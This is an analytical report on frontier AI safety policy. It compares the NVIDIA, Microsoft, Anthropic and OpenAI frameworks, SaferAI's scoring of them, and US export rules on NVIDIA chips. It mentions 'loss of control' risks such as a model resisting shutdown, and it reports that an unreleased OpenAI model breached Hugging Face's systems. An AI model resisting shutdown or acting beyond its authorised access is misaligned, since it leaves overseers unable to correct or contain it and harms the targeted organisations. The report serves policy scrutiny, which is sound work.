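The approval process may be stricter than this definition suggests, because a model reaches MR5 through undefined capabilities or high autonomy, whether or not it outperforms its rivals. NVIDIA sells Ultra as a general-purpose model for long-running autonomous agents. That looks like MR5, or MR4 if NVIDIA counts its capabilities as varied but distinct. If it is MR5, an independent committee should have approved it before its release in June 2026. Ultra's model card refers developers to the V-model, a method from the 2025 framework that pairs each stage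 of design with a stage of testing. This suggests the framework's methods are still in use, but advice to customers about testing doesn't show that a committee approved the model.

Ultra also shows how much depends on whether a rule looks at capabilities or at computing. NVIDIA reports 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, so by the rule of thumb pre-training took

6 × (5.5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

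This estimate is below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but it leaves out post-training, for which NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models. Post-training and the teacher models would have to add over half as much computing again to take Ultra past the EU threshold, so Ultra is probably below it but at or near the top of NVIDIA's own scale. Simkin and colleagues consider their criteria a better proxy for risk than compute thresholds, and here those criteria give the stricter result.

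### Microsoft's tests and risk levels

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* tracks five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** significant help to someone trying to develop and use one.
- **Offensive cyberoperations:** significant help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks.
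- **Advanced autonomy:** completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research.
- **Loss of control:** undermining human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs at scale.

Microsoft begins with a leading-indicator assessment, which looks for general abilities that tend to precede the dangerous ones. The assessment uses benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. Microsoft chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, to leave room for improvement to show. It runs the assessment during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment, then at least every six months.

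This is an easy way to pick out models that need closer study, but it depends on benchmarks that Microsoft itself considers unreliable. Microsoft wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that many widely used benchmarks "fail to translate well to real-world settings". A model might also be unusually good at something narrow, such as manipulation, and still get ordinary scores on mathematics and coding tests. Microsoft says it intends to move towards testing the dangerous capabilities directly at this stage.

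Microsoft assesses a model in more depth if it shows "frontier capabilities". Testers try to bring out the most the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it for the task, improving the prompts or giving it tools. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weight models. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. Some of these evaluators get access to the model, while others only review tests that Microsoft has run.

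The result is a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each capability. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules, while high and critical ratings require further review and safeguards. The thresholds are descriptions, not test scores:

| Capability | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Some help to an expert with a known threat | Meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to someone with a science education with a known one | Meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or far lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |
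| Offensive cyberoperations | Partly automates a low-skilled attacker's preparations for simple attacks, such as phishing | Meaningful help to a low- or medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks | Meaningful help to a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major flaws, or new ways for experts to break into hardened targets |
| Advanced autonomy | Tasks worth a few hours of human work, with human help on complex errors | Tasks worth several days of human work, or nearly all coding at expert level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |
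| Loss of control | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Two of the five capabilities have no thresholds. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them before deployment and what level of risk to accept. Until it decides, its staff can study a model that resists shutdown, but they have no agreed line between medium and high risk. Microsoft's ban on customers intentionally using its generative AI services to manipulate people is a partial substitute for a manipulation threshold, but it does little to address danger from the model itself.

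### Who decides, and when Microsoft must pause

If a Microsoft model rates high for cyberoperations, the company must restrict access to the weights, encrypt them and have security testers try to steal them. It might also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for abuse and release it first to a small group of trusted users. Microsoft then tests the model again, and the rating must fall to medium or low.

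If it does, staff send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Staff must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh that risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow secure deployment. The executives make the final decision. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, but no outsider can veto a release.

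If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause development and deployment until its safeguards are sufficient. This is the strongest commitment in the document. Because it applies to any such risk, it could cover loss of control even without a threshold for it, but Microsoft decides whether a safeguard is sufficient. The promise is voluntary unless Microsoft qualifies as a large frontier developer, in which case California could penalise a breach.

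### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft's first framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), tracked only weapons, cyberoperations and autonomy. The revision added loss of control and manipulation to the tracked risks. It also added a round of leading-indicator tests after post-training and a promise to disclose the role of outside evaluators where applicable. The revision changed which models Microsoft tests, with mixed effects.

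In 2025, Microsoft promised to test any model that it was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any model pre-trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the 2026 version of its framework, it instead tests models covered by the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. For a model on the EU market, the threshold is now probably 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the old figure. But Microsoft no longer promises to test a model simply because it expects the model to be very capable. For a Microsoft model trained with as much compute as Nemotron 3 Ultra, the 2025 version could have required a test because of the model's expected capabilities, while the 2026 version probably would not.

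The 2025 version also defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six general abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. As with NVIDIA's definition, a model that only matched the best would not have qualified. The 2026 version still uses the term to determine which models get a deeper assessment, but no longer defines it. Microsoft can now assess models that the old definition would have excluded, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when it should have assessed a model and didn't.

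Microsoft has made some checks less frequent. It used to promise a new deeper assessment at least every six months, and now promises one only after a material change in a deployed model's risk profile. It also now reviews the framework at least once a year instead of every six months. According to the change log, the new timings follow regulatory obligations and emerging industry standards.

### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

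Microsoft also runs the leading-indicator assessment when it substantially fine-tunes a model, its own or another company's. Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the base model, the same fraction as in the European Commission's guidelines.

Nemotron 3 Ultra makes a convenient example, because NVIDIA has published the figures needed for an estimate. If Microsoft fine-tuned it, the threshold would be

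6.6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is equivalent to training Ultra on another 6.7 trillion tokens. Adapting a model to a particular product usually takes far less compute. Fine-tuning Ultra on 10 billion tokens would use about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/600 of the threshold.

For another company's frontier model whose training compute is unknown, Microsoft assumes a base of 10²⁵ FLOP:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

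The 20,000-chip cluster from the first section would take about 46 hours to do that much computation. The default is cautious for very large models. If the base model had actually used 10²⁶ FLOP, a third would be 3.3 × 10²⁵, so Microsoft would start testing at a tenth of that.

Even so, the rule can miss large gains in ability. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA improved Nemotron 3 Super by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The smaller model has 12 billion active parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens at this stage, with Ultra's base model as its teacher. By the rule of thumb, this training took about 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, a forty-sixth of Microsoft's default threshold. The total would still be far below the threshold if it included the teacher's computation. After further training, Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 51.78% on SWE-bench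 Pro, a test of software engineering, and beat Ultra.

NVIDIA has not published computing figures for every later stage, so the whole project may have used much more. But if Microsoft improved another company's model in a similar way, it could plausibly stay below the threshold while making the model much better at a skill that counts as a warning sign under Microsoft's own framework. Fine-tuning that makes a model refuse fewer dangerous requests can take even less computing.

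### Models that Microsoft hosts but did not build

One sentence in Microsoft's framework seems to cover any model that falls under the frontier laws, whoever made it. Read alone, it would bring in OpenAI's largest models on Azure. But the surrounding text concerns Microsoft's own most advanced models, and the appendix states that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". The narrower reading is almost certainly the intended one. It has the following results:

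| Case | Microsoft's role | Does the framework require an assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft trains an MAI model covered by a frontier law | Developer | Yes |
| Microsoft fine-tunes another company's model above the one-third threshold | Developer of the modified version | Yes |
| Microsoft fine-tunes another company's model below the threshold | Developer of the modified version | No, unless a frontier law covers the result |
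| Microsoft offers an unmodified OpenAI model on Azure | Cloud supplier | No |
| Microsoft offers unmodified Nemotron models on Foundry, its platform for AI models | Cloud supplier | No |
| A customer trains or fine-tunes a model on Azure | Cloud supplier | No |

Models outside the framework are still subject to other controls. Microsoft has a broader AI governance programme for the models and systems it develops and deploys, and its conditions of use apply to customers. In its report to the OECD, Microsoft said that a central team, independent of the product teams, tests high-risk AI models and products. But the framework does not subject hosted models to the ratings, executive decision or pause clause described above. If an OpenAI model on Azure reached what Microsoft would call a critical level for cyberoperations, the framework would not require Microsoft to withdraw it.

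NVIDIA's framework has a similar limit. It covers model files, software packages containing models, online access to models, and AI systems built into products such as robots. It mentions chips only as equipment for running tests. Simkin and colleagues mention know-your-customer checks, but for heavy users of a model, not buyers of chips.

### Scale AI

Scale AI has no known duty to publish a framework of this kind, because it did not sign the Seoul commitments and probably falls outside the frontier laws. It may still have published one voluntarily. This assessment is based on the lists of signatories and the legal thresholds, not on a search of Scale AI's publications.

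Neither framework would suit Scale AI well, because both are written for models whose release the company controls, while Scale AI mostly supplies data for models that its customers release. Scale AI makes its equivalent decision earlier, when a developer orders training examples. A useful policy would have to cover which orders Scale AI refuses, such as requests for detailed instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, and who in the company can refuse them.

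## How these frameworks compare with those of model developers

On paper, Microsoft's framework resembles those of the leading model developers more than NVIDIA's does because it uses capability thresholds. The developers' policies have grown less alike. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, and in August OpenAI said it was rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

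### Five policies side by side

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had revised it four times by July. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

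The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to remain in force until the company finishes rewriting it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a document for regulators in California and the EU called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the same title as Microsoft's. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach.

The table uses version 3.0 of the framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares this version with eleven other frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

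| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | February 2026 | August 2025 |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, including one for novel chemical or biological weapons | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Low to critical for weapons, cyberoperations and autonomy; none yet for loss of control or manipulation | None; five risk levels instead |
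| Security levels | Version 2.2 used "AI Safety Levels"; version 3.4 has notes on them in an appendix | Detailed for High, not for Critical | Recommends levels from a scale by the research organisation RAND | High: resist most cybercrime groups and insiders. Critical: still in development | No tiers; restricts access to weights if frontier capabilities appear |
| Outside testing | External review of risk reports | Security audits at High; tests of safeguards if OpenAI thinks them necessary | Possible, no firm promise | Yes, to an extent that depends on the model's risk | No outside check of safeguards |
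| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2.2 | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group; the board may reverse them | An "appropriate governance function" | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Independent committee at the top level, business unit leader at the next |
| Pausing | No promise to pause unilaterally | Halts development at Critical if safeguards fall short | Sets conditions for halting development and deployment | Pauses both if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Can pause development "when necessary" |
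| Reports on each model | Risk reports, with rules on publication and redaction | Tests, results and reasons for major releases | No promise to publish test results | Capabilities, limits, tests and risk rating | No promise of continuing public risk reports |

Microsoft's promise to pause is now stronger than Anthropic's and broader than OpenAI's promise to halt development, which applies at the Critical level. Each company judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

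The weapons thresholds are worded similarly but use different baselines. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Microsoft's is today's tools, including open-weight models.

Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 40% with the best open-weight model and 45% with a new model. The new model adds 35 percentage points over OpenAI's baseline, the 2021 tools, but only 5 over Microsoft's, the best open-weight model. Microsoft treats this comparison as one factor among several, but each stronger open-weight model, including any from NVIDIA, makes it easier for Microsoft to rate its own next model as low risk.

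Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks both describe in some detail how to secure models rated High, but give little detail for models rated Critical. Microsoft says that security for critical models needs "further work and investment". This gap had become a practical problem by September 2026, because OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. It scores twelve companies on 65 criteria from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI.

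The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and how it would measure that risk. Risk treatment covers security and other safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks those decisions. Within each group, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgment of what matters most.

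For each criterion, a framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company that "will" do something earns more than one that "may consider" it. One researcher scored the first three groups, a second scored governance, and two others checked the results for consistency. Microsoft's total, for example, is

(7 + 13 + 28 + 24) ÷ 4 = 18%

| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
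|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Every company scores badly because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach. The bottom row gives a fairer target, the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

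Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Raising the score on one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to the total, so scoring six or seven criteria differently by that amount would close the gap between NVIDIA and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues also give Microsoft 24% for governance in their results and 27% in their discussion. Both companies score about 15 points or more below Anthropic and OpenAI, a gap too large to explain this way.

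### Where the gaps are

The industry's largest gap between typical and best practice is in governance, at 55 points. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors. AI companies could copy these arrangements, but few have, and the median score for having an executive risk officer is zero.

Microsoft scored better on governance than it did overall. It received the highest mark of any company for internal audit (50%) and for explaining its governance structure (90%), and was the only one to name clear owners for risks. It also scored 49% for the detail of its security measures, compared with 40% for Anthropic and OpenAI. Its weakest area was risk identification, where it tied for last.

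That score is probably out of date. Stelling and colleagues credit Microsoft with reviewing its framework every six months, so they appear to have scored the 2025 version. The 2026 version describes open-ended testing for unknown dangers, monitoring for new risks and incidents, and modeling of how particular threats could unfold. But even if Microsoft now matched the best practice on every criterion for risk identification, its total would rise by only 10 percentage points, to 28%.

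NVIDIA's strengths are in daily engineering work. It received the highest marks for risk culture (75%) and for emergency procedures (75%), largely because it promises regular safety drills. It is furthest behind Anthropic in risk treatment, by 27 points. Stelling and colleagues describe its hazard scoring as "sophisticated", despite the impossible score in its example. They say they assess whether a company describes a process, not whether the process works well.

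All twelve companies share some gaps. None scored above 10% for finding unknown risks, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Every company scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. An outside test arranged by Microsoft or OpenAI may be useful, but neither company's framework guarantees that the public will learn about an unfavorable result.

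Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company with the best mark on every criterion would score 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, and suggest on that basis that the industry may not yet have good methods in this area. The figure looks wrong, because 28% is OpenAI's own score and OpenAI did not have the best mark on every criterion. On how secure a model must be at each capability level, OpenAI got 10% and the Emirati company G42 got 90%. The best achievable scores for this group of criteria and for the total are therefore higher than those reported, so companies could improve more by copying one another than the reported scores imply.

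### METR's count and SaferAI's earlier ratings

METR's comparison lists nine elements of a safety policy and records which companies include them. Microsoft's policy includes all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. NVIDIA's includes five. It lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, and a schedule for testing.

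METR found every element it checks for in Microsoft's framework. SaferAI, which scores how fully a company has worked out each element, gave it 18%. Together, the results suggest that Microsoft has copied the structure of the developers' frameworks without matching the detail of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

METR also has a stake in the policy structure it looks for, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. NVIDIA's framework starts from a product and its hazards, as car safety engineering does, so it was likely to score lower on METR's list. That doesn't excuse all four omissions, because a company that works from hazards can still say when it will test a model and what result would stop a release.

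SaferAI's October 2024 ratings do not independently confirm its later study, because Stelling and colleagues describe them as the first version of the same project. The main change is that SaferAI used to count all public documents, including research papers, and now counts only frameworks. Three of the study's six authors, including SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos, also helped write the proposal that supplied the criteria. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

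NVIDIA's framework, written by Simkin and colleagues, cites an earlier SaferAI method for rating developers, but the company did not receive a high score.

### Reports on particular models

Outsiders need reports on specific models to see whether a company has kept the promises in its framework. Developers often publish these reports as system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found.

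In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI concluded after further tests that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as it had earlier said the model might. It based this rating on Astra's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that the rating required stronger safeguards. The tests were largely its own, but the finding is specific enough for outsiders to challenge.

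Anthropic has published similar detail. METR notes that Anthropic ran trials to see how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks, tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of biology questions.

Microsoft similarly says it will publish a model's capabilities, limits and risk classification, along with the relevant evaluations, but will withhold details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive. According to The Stack, the company has released a technical paper and a model card for MAI-Thinking-1. These fulfil the promise only if they include the model's risk classification, so general benchmark results would not be enough. Publishing a model card also does not show that Microsoft completed the full assessment.

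Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* describes a cybersecurity model that the company offers only in a private preview, for use inside a system codenamed MDASH. Microsoft restricts access because advanced cyber abilities can serve both attack and defence. This decision is consistent with its framework, which includes release to a small group as a safeguard.

The framework may not have required Microsoft to assess this model at all. The model inherits some of its language support from MAI-Code-1-Flash, which suggests that Microsoft built it by further training a general coding model. Such training can fall below Microsoft's one-third threshold, so the company could build a model it considers too sensitive for general release without having to rate it for cyber risk. Microsoft says it evaluated the model for safety, but it could have done so under its general AI programme.

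The model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra gives benchmark results and testing advice, but it does not show how NVIDIA rated the model's risk or who approved its release. A report comparable to OpenAI's would give the model's risk level, its scores for each of NVIDIA's four frontier hazards before and after safeguards, and the committee's decision.

Nemotron has one advantage over the developers' closed models. Anyone can download it, so an outside laboratory can measure its dangerous abilities without NVIDIA's permission. The laboratory still cannot find out what NVIDIA knew when it released the model.

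### Documents and conduct

A good framework is weak evidence that a company will behave well. OpenAI ranked second in SaferAI's study, and about seven months later one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

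A company can also do more than its framework requires. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the need for stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence about Astra. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since paused some internal training, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and made models pass a safety review before each new stage. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. If OpenAI's own account is accurate, the company's practice has become stricter while its published framework, and hence its score, has stayed the same.

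Microsoft may also involve outsiders more than its score reflects. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for external audit and review, but Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes work on evaluation with government institutes in the US, UK, Australia and Singapore, and a testing alliance with 18 universities. However, joint research on testing does not commit Microsoft to let any of these partners examine a particular model before release.

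Assessments that cover more than frameworks partly match SaferAI's. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, because OpenAI runs a broader set of tests and works with varied outside testers. Lower rankings depend more on the method. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

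The document still matters because regulators and the public can hold a company to it. In California, a large frontier developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a promise to "consider" a pause is hard to break. A low score can therefore reveal a weakness even in a company that behaves well, because outsiders would have few clear commitments to cite if its conduct worsened.

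NVIDIA and Microsoft could also argue that they build less capable models than the leading developers and can reasonably promise less. Microsoft calls its framework "targeted and proportional", and it would make little sense to guard a small translation model like Astra. Strict promises are also easier to make for a company that doesn't expect to have to act on them. Stelling and colleagues suggest this as one reason companies outside the five leading developers have the top mark on 24 of the 65 criteria.

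This defence justifies lighter safeguards today, but it does not justify failing to define the capability threshold at which stronger ones begin. A threshold places almost no burden on a company until a model approaches it, and it is easier to set honestly before a valuable product depends on where it is set. Microsoft has set thresholds for three of its five tracked capabilities, while NVIDIA has set none for its four frontier hazards. NVIDIA calls Nemotron 4 a frontier model and will not be able to recall its weights after releasing them.

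## NVIDIA as a chip supplier under export rules and chip-tracking proposals

Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales of NVIDIA's most powerful chips to China through export controls, which are legal limits on the goods companies may sell to certain countries or buyers. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring a way to track the chips after sale. These rules apply to NVIDIA as a supplier and are separate from its framework for the models it builds.

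### Why regulate the hardware?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues for governing AI through its computing hardware, or compute. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and more compute had reliably produced more capable models. A government that can see and direct large amounts of compute therefore has influence over the most capable systems.

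They argue that this is practical because compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few firms. Large training runs need thousands of chips, housed in buildings that are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only ASML builds. Data, algorithms and skilled people do not have all four properties to the same degree.

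Sastry and colleagues think governments would miss too much if they waited and regulated only how people use finished models, because people can steal or share copies of a model and run them on little hardware. A model could also cause serious harm inside the company that built it, before its release. They acknowledge that compute is only a rough proxy for danger, that changes requiring little compute can make a model less safe after training, and that export controls may push China to make its own chips sooner.

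### How well the argument fits NVIDIA

Data centres are much easier to detect than chips. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, in systems of eight that draw 10.2 kilowatts each, need more than 25 megawatts. The newest US rule starts to apply at about 750 such chips, which need only

(750 ÷ 8) × 10.2 ≈ 956 kilowatts

An ordinary small data centre can use that much, and a satellite photograph would not show which chips were inside.

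NVIDIA knows its direct customers, but they are often not the final users. Other companies build its chips into servers, distributors resell the servers, and data centres rent them out. After a resale, NVIDIA can identify the new owner only if someone tells it, software on the machine reports back, or the owner asks for help, all of which a smuggler would avoid. NVIDIA says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to the Tom's Hardware article *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

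NVIDIA can exclude a buyer only until delivery, because whoever then holds the chip controls its power and network connection.

Chips are easy to quantify on paper. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. NVIDIA's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

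990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

TPP measures what a chip can do, so a chip has the same TPP whether it is used to answer shopping questions or to train a frontier model. Most AI computing runs finished models for users.

The concentration of supply is the strongest part of the argument. Sastry and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%, based on sources from 2021 and 2023, though this excludes non-GPU accelerators such as Google's own. NVIDIA's customers are much less concentrated, with smaller clouds and other businesses accounting for over two-fifths of its data-centre sales. NVIDIA can check buyers at the point of sale, but tracking the chips after that involves many owners in many countries.

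### US rules on China, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued its first broad limits on AI chips on 7 October 2022. NVIDIA could no longer sell its best accelerators, the A100 and H100, to China without a licence, so it designed versions with slower links between chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits a year later and stopped sales of those versions too. NVIDIA then designed the H20, a much weaker chip that stayed within the new limits.

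In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA it needed a licence for the H20 as well, which halted sales. In July the government promised to grant licences. Officials also proposed that NVIDIA and its rival AMD hand over 15% of their revenue from China, but had not finalised the plan by November 2025, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip as Huang warns China could seize AI lead*. That month the White House blocked the B30A, a reduced version of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, judged that even the B30A would be more than twice as powerful as the best chip from China's Huawei.

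The policy soon loosened again. On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, but its TPP is more than six times that of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS would now judge applications for chips up to roughly the H200's level case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them.

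The government can also collect money from these sales. Every shipment must go through a US testing laboratory before export, and the chips would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they entered the country for testing, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts over US export controls*. US rules still allow licensed sales of the H20 and H200 but bar Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips.

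The board reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days after he resigned, ending Kress's time in charge. Trump, whose administration decides what NVIDIA may export, said that he had pressed the board to reinstate Huang, as Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) report in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can rent NVIDIA chips in another country instead of importing them. The Institute for Progress estimates that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Nikkei Asia figures that Singh cites in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*.

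BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or with parent companies there access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of the limit to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

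The limit is far below the size of a frontier training cluster. If each of 750 chips sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the cluster would need

10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 386 days, to reach the compute level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. California's 10²⁶ threshold would take more than ten years. A Chinese company could still use a cluster of that size to run or adapt existing models. The limit counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one large cluster between connected sites.

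The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It makes an exception for companies with headquarters or parents in the United States if the supplier files monthly reports. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

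BIS also says that its older controls always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company was the main remote user of a foreign data centre. It advises companies that read the controls more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, NVIDIA or its customers may have broken the law with deals they thought were legal.

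### What NVIDIA must check about buyers

NVIDIA's duties under export rules depend on where the chips are going. The rules apply to the company that exports the chips, which may be a server maker instead of NVIDIA.

An exporter selling H200s to China must show that the sale will not make US customers wait longer for chips. For each product, its total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other countries, and confirm that the sale breaks no rules on military or other prohibited users.

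The buyer must carry out know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is and what the purchase is for. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. NVIDIA cannot confirm this from its own records, so it has to rely on the buyer's checks.

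According to Fenwick's *BIS Opens Door Increasing AI Chip Exports China*, one export condition requires the exporter to verify that the buyer and its cloud customers will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users they have not disclosed to BIS. The condition sets no safety standard for the models.

For data centres outside China, the exporter must ask how the operator checks its customers and whether anyone in China owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. NVIDIA therefore can't protect itself by not asking. It must also look beyond the direct customer, because the rule covers a non-Chinese company that rents chips to train models for a Chinese one.

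A data centre operator that starts with local customers and later takes on Chinese ones must get a licence, and NVIDIA must have warned it of this duty at the time of sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises suppliers to consider whether they could detect such a change after delivery. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence by mid-February 2027 if they want to continue.

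### What is known about smuggling

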